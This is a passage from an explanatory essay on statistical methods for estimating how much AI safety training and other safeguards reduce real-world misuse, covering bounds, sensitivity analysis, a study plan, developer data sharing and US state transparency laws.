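Because of these objections, a percentage reduction measured for common misuse can't be applied directly to rare misuse. A 30% reduction in fraud, for example, is very weak evidence about whether safety training reduces biological attacks by 3% or 80%. Studies of common misuse can still show how often people retry after a refusal and how long a safeguard lasts before users find a way round it, but they are a much poorer guide to how many attackers would find a substitute and how well it would work.

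Researchers can test how well results for one kind of misuse apply to another by starting with kinds they can count. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) argues for comparing how four categories of threat actor exploit AI. A similar comparison could measure s, the share of stopped people who succeed elsewhere, separately for fraud, hacking, sexual images and extremist propaganda. If s were close to 0.5 for all four, that value would be a reasonable starting estimate for rarer crimes. If s ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the same safeguards (with b = 0.6 and q = 0.8) would reduce misuse by anywhere from 50% to 17%. The range for mass-casualty attacks should be at least as wide.

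## Combining the measurements into one estimate

No published study appears to have measured all three inputs to the net-reduction formula: the share of attempts that safeguards stop (b), the share of stopped people who succeed elsewhere (s), and the relative harm they do there (q). To estimate the net effect, researchers have to combine figures from several studies, and each figure has its own uncertainty.

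### From three ranges to one

The net reduction as a share of attempts is b × (1 − s × q). Suppose, using invented ranges, that the evidence on some kind of misuse puts b between 0.4 and 0.7, s between 0.5 and 0.9, and q between 0.6 and 1.0.

The net reduction is smallest when b is at the bottom of its range and s and q are at the top: 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 1.0) = 4%. It is largest in the opposite case: 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 49%. The safeguards might therefore achieve almost nothing or prevent nearly half the harm. An exact measurement of one input would narrow the range:

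| Input measured | Value found | Net reduction | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% to 49% | 45 points |
| s | 0.7 | 12% to 41% | 29 points |
| q | 0.8 | 11% to 42% | 31 points |
| b | 0.55 | 6% to 39% | 33 points |

Measuring s helps most here, though not by much, and different input ranges could easily change the ranking. If b could range from 0.2 to 0.8, finding that b is 0.5 would leave a range of 5% to 35%, while finding that s is 0.7 would leave 6% to 46%. How much a measurement helps also depends on its result. With the original ranges, finding that b is 0.4 would leave 4% to 28%, but finding that it is 0.7 would leave 7% to 49%, which is hardly better than before. Researchers should repeat the calculation with their own ranges before deciding which study to pay for.

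The result can reach either end of the full range, 4% to 49%, only if all three inputs are at their extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a standard method to judge which results are more likely. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each input, and a computer calculates the result for many random combinations. If every value in the three invented ranges is equally likely and the inputs are unrelated, about 90% of combinations give a net reduction between 11% and 38%. But s and q may well be related, because a good substitute that is easy to find raises both, and this would widen the 90% range without changing the full range.

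SaferAI, which developed the method, checked whether its reviewers would notice bad numbers. It altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a security expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and an expert who notices an altered figure may still be wrong about the true one.

The formula also treats every attempt as either stopped or fully successful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers. It can let them attack more often, succeed more often, or attack larger or better-defended targets. If refusals leave a criminal able to attack a small firm but not a bank, the formula counts the attack on the small firm as a success with the usual amount of harm, and so understates how much harm the refusals prevented.

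### Estimating b from effort

Clymer and colleagues propose a method that a developer could use to estimate b from the time testers need to get past its safeguards, without observing real offenders. Experts estimate how much time offenders would be willing to spend on an attack, and how their chance of success grows with that time.

In a simplified example, an attack requires 200 answers. An offender can get 10 a day from a model without safeguards, so the work takes 20 days. Testers find that getting past the safeguards adds 40 days. If 40% of offenders would persist for 20 days but only 10% would persist for 60, the safeguards stop three-quarters of those who would have succeeded, so b is 0.75.

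Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also design the tests to understate how well safeguards work, which makes sense for a developer trying to show that an AI model is safe. A study of how much harm safeguards prevent should therefore treat the result as a lower limit on b rather than a best guess. The result also covers all the safeguards tested, not just safety training.

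### Bounds and best guesses

Some uncertainty would remain however many people researchers studied. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, calls a quantity partially identified when the data are compatible with more than one value. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people after a refusal and find that 300 succeeded elsewhere and 200 gave up, but lose track of the other 500. The true s could be anywhere from 0.3, if all 500 gave up, to 0.8, if they all succeeded. Following a million people would not narrow this range if researchers still lost track of half of them.

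Researchers can narrow these bounds by making assumptions about the missing people. With b = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Assumption about the 500 missing people | s | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 0.8 | 22% to 46% |
| At least as likely to succeed elsewhere as the others | 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% to 31% |
| Exactly as likely as the others | 0.6 | 31% |

The second assumption is plausible, because people who cover their tracks probably know more about the alternatives. The third is harder to defend, but it is the only one that produces a single number. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off the economist Charles Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he recommends starting with assumptions weak enough to be credible, then showing what stronger ones would add. *Microeconometrics with Partial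 Identification* (2020) also recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the bounds.

Without any assumptions, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Suppose half of all users have a strict model and 10% of them misuse it, while the other half have a lax model and 20% misuse it. Nobody knows how either group would have behaved with the other model, so anywhere from none to all of them might have misused it. Giving all users the strict model instead of the lax one could therefore lower the misuse rate by as much as 55 percentage points or raise it by as much as 45. Assuming that strictness never causes anyone to misuse a model rules out a rise, but the effect could still be zero.

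People who commission research often dislike bounds. Manski recalls the economist Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." But a single number can hide a disagreement about assumptions. Suppose two analysts both accept a measured b of 0.55. One assumes the lowest values of s and q in the invented ranges and reports a 39% reduction, while the other assumes the highest and reports 6%. Manski calls such contradictory claims "dueling certitudes". He also criticises researchers who avoid uncertainty by precisely measuring something less important. That criticism applies to using a refusal rate to show how much harm safety training prevents.

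Reporting only bounds can also leave out useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) notes that two datasets can produce identical bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect on some group of people. For example, a developer that rolls out a safeguard to users in random order might show convincingly that the safeguard reduces misuse on the developer's own service by 60%, even if the bounds on its effect on total misuse include zero. A report should give both the bounds and the estimate for the developer's service.

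### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An unmeasured confounder can also make a comparison between services wrong. Researchers can calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to erase the result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) traces this approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Researchers argued then that confounding alone could not explain the link, because nobody had found a factor strong enough.

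The usual measure is the E-value, which the statisticians VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. If RR is the ratio of the two rates, with the larger rate on top, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the earlier example, the misuse rates after adjusting for capability were 60 cases per million users for lax developers and 30 for strict ones, a ratio of 2. The E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden confounder such as a desire for secrecy could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common among users of lax developers' models and made people 3.4 times as likely to misuse a model. If one of these figures were lower, the other would have to be higher.

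Researchers can also check a particular confounder. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the largest ratio that a confounder could produce by itself:

largest ratio = (x × y) / (x + y − 1)

Here x is how many times as common the confounder is in one group as in the other, and y is how many times it multiplies the risk. If both are 2, the confounder could produce a ratio of at most 1.33, which would leave at least a 1.5-fold difference between strict and lax developers. In the earlier example of users who wanted secrecy, x was 4 and y was 10, which could produce a ratio of up to 3.1, more than enough to account for the whole observed difference.

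An E-value of 3.4 is only mildly reassuring in this field, since differences in quality and cost could explain even the fourfold gap between Flux and Stable Diffusion in the share of altered versions that target real people. Random error weakens the result further. If the confidence interval for the ratio of 2 runs from 1.2 to 3.3, a confounder with x and y both only 1.7 could make the data compatible with no effect.

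The E-value doesn't show how likely such a confounder is. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes assigning probabilities to different strengths of confounding and calculating the chance that confounding explains the result. That chance is more useful to know, but researchers have to choose the probabilities, often with little evidence. Neither method corrects for differences in detection, which need a separate check.

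### A study plan

A study of a change in safeguards could follow these steps:

1. Fix the harm and the effect. For example, researchers might estimate how many fewer people appear in NSII, whichever tool made it, when one developer tightens its safeguards and its rivals do not. They should also state whether the estimate concerns safety training or all the safeguards together.
2. Register the analysis. Researchers publish their definitions, dates and comparison groups before they see the results. The estimates of Grok's sexualised output differed so much that anyone choosing among them afterwards could largely choose the answer.
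3. Date the safeguard change by when it reached users, not by when the developer announced it. If scores on the same test requests barely change, there may be nothing to study.
4. Collect several outcomes, such as harmful answers, images on forums and complaints from victims. With five unrelated outcomes and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Researchers should therefore report all five and use a stricter threshold, such as 1%.
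5. Include likely substitutes. Researchers should count the same harm in the same way at the places where blocked users might go, starting well before the change. For models that run on private computers, they may have to use bounds.
6. Run placebo tests on earlier dates and on kinds of misuse that the change should not affect. The registered plan should say what result would count as a failure, so that nobody can explain it away later.
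7. Report bounds, from the weakest assumptions to the strongest, with the effect on the developer's own service shown separately.

The study should also run long enough for attacks to develop. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a technique that defeats every safeguard on a model. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, partly because each attack takes time. A study that ended after six weeks would have missed most of the change.

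### What developers would need to share

Outsiders can carry out parts of this plan, but for most closed services they would also need the developer's records:

- the date of each change to safety training, filters and bans, with the model versions it affected
- refused and completed requests in each category of harm, and how many people made them
- the methods used to detect misuse, their error rates, and when they changed

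*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of psychological harm, recommends that companies share anonymised records of uncertain cases as well as confirmed ones, and publish safety results whether or not they are favourable. For misuse, a sample of uncertain cases would also help researchers check what each company counts as misuse.

Privacy is the most obvious objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a researcher to read. Most of the plan needs only counts, and a company can add small random errors to them so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. An error of about 10 would hardly matter in a count of 3,000 refused requests, but would make a count of 12 useless. Adding errors therefore works better for requests about fraud than for requests about biological weapons, which are rarer.

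Companies can also reasonably object that the data would help offenders. A table of the requests that most often succeed would show people what to try, and a description of detection methods would help them avoid bans. A company could publish broad categories after a delay of several months and show the details only to approved researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which academics get limited samples, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators can demand what they need. It also notes that detailed logs can expose faults that companies don't want to make public, which may be the hardest objection to overcome.

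Researchers can sometimes get answers without seeing the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets a researcher send a question to a company, which approves it and returns only the answer. In a trial with the video site Dailymotion, researchers wrote their code using mock data, and the company let it run on the real records. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

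A second trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. The enclave let the institute test a model without seeing its weights and kept the test questions hidden from Anthropic. The model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public, so the trial showed that the procedure worked but not whether a company would trust it with real secrets.

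These tools address much of the concern about privacy and trade secrets, but a company can still refuse a question it doesn't like. Beers and Toner recommend legal protection for outside auditors and laws that require companies to cooperate with important research. Researchers would also need some assurance that a company had not deleted inconvenient records first, and OpenMined hopes to provide this in later versions of its tools.

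### What American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for developers of the most advanced models, but they provide little of the necessary data. California's law requires developers to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't require developers to report how often a model refuses requests or how many people misuse it.

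Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most misuse falls outside the definition. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a fraud ring or a website full of NSII would not normally count. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

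One provision requires a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. This could help to date a major change of policy, but would probably not reveal a new filter or another round of safety training.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office can make further rules, so the requirements may grow.

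Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, which won't necessarily produce figures on misuse. Requiring developers to publish dated safeguard changes and counts of refused and completed requests would probably help this kind of research more.

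### Questions for judging a claim

These questions apply equally to claims that safeguards reduced misuse and claims that they did not:

- What did the researchers count: refusals, harmful answers, people misusing one service, or total harm?
- Which safeguard changed, on what date, and did anything else change with it?
- Would the researchers have been equally likely to detect misuse in both groups or periods?
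- What is the comparison group, and could blocked users have moved into it?
- Did the researchers choose their outcomes and dates before seeing the results?
- How strong would a hidden confounder have to be to erase the effect?
- Does the conclusion concern the same kind of misuse and the same kind of offender as the data?
- If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
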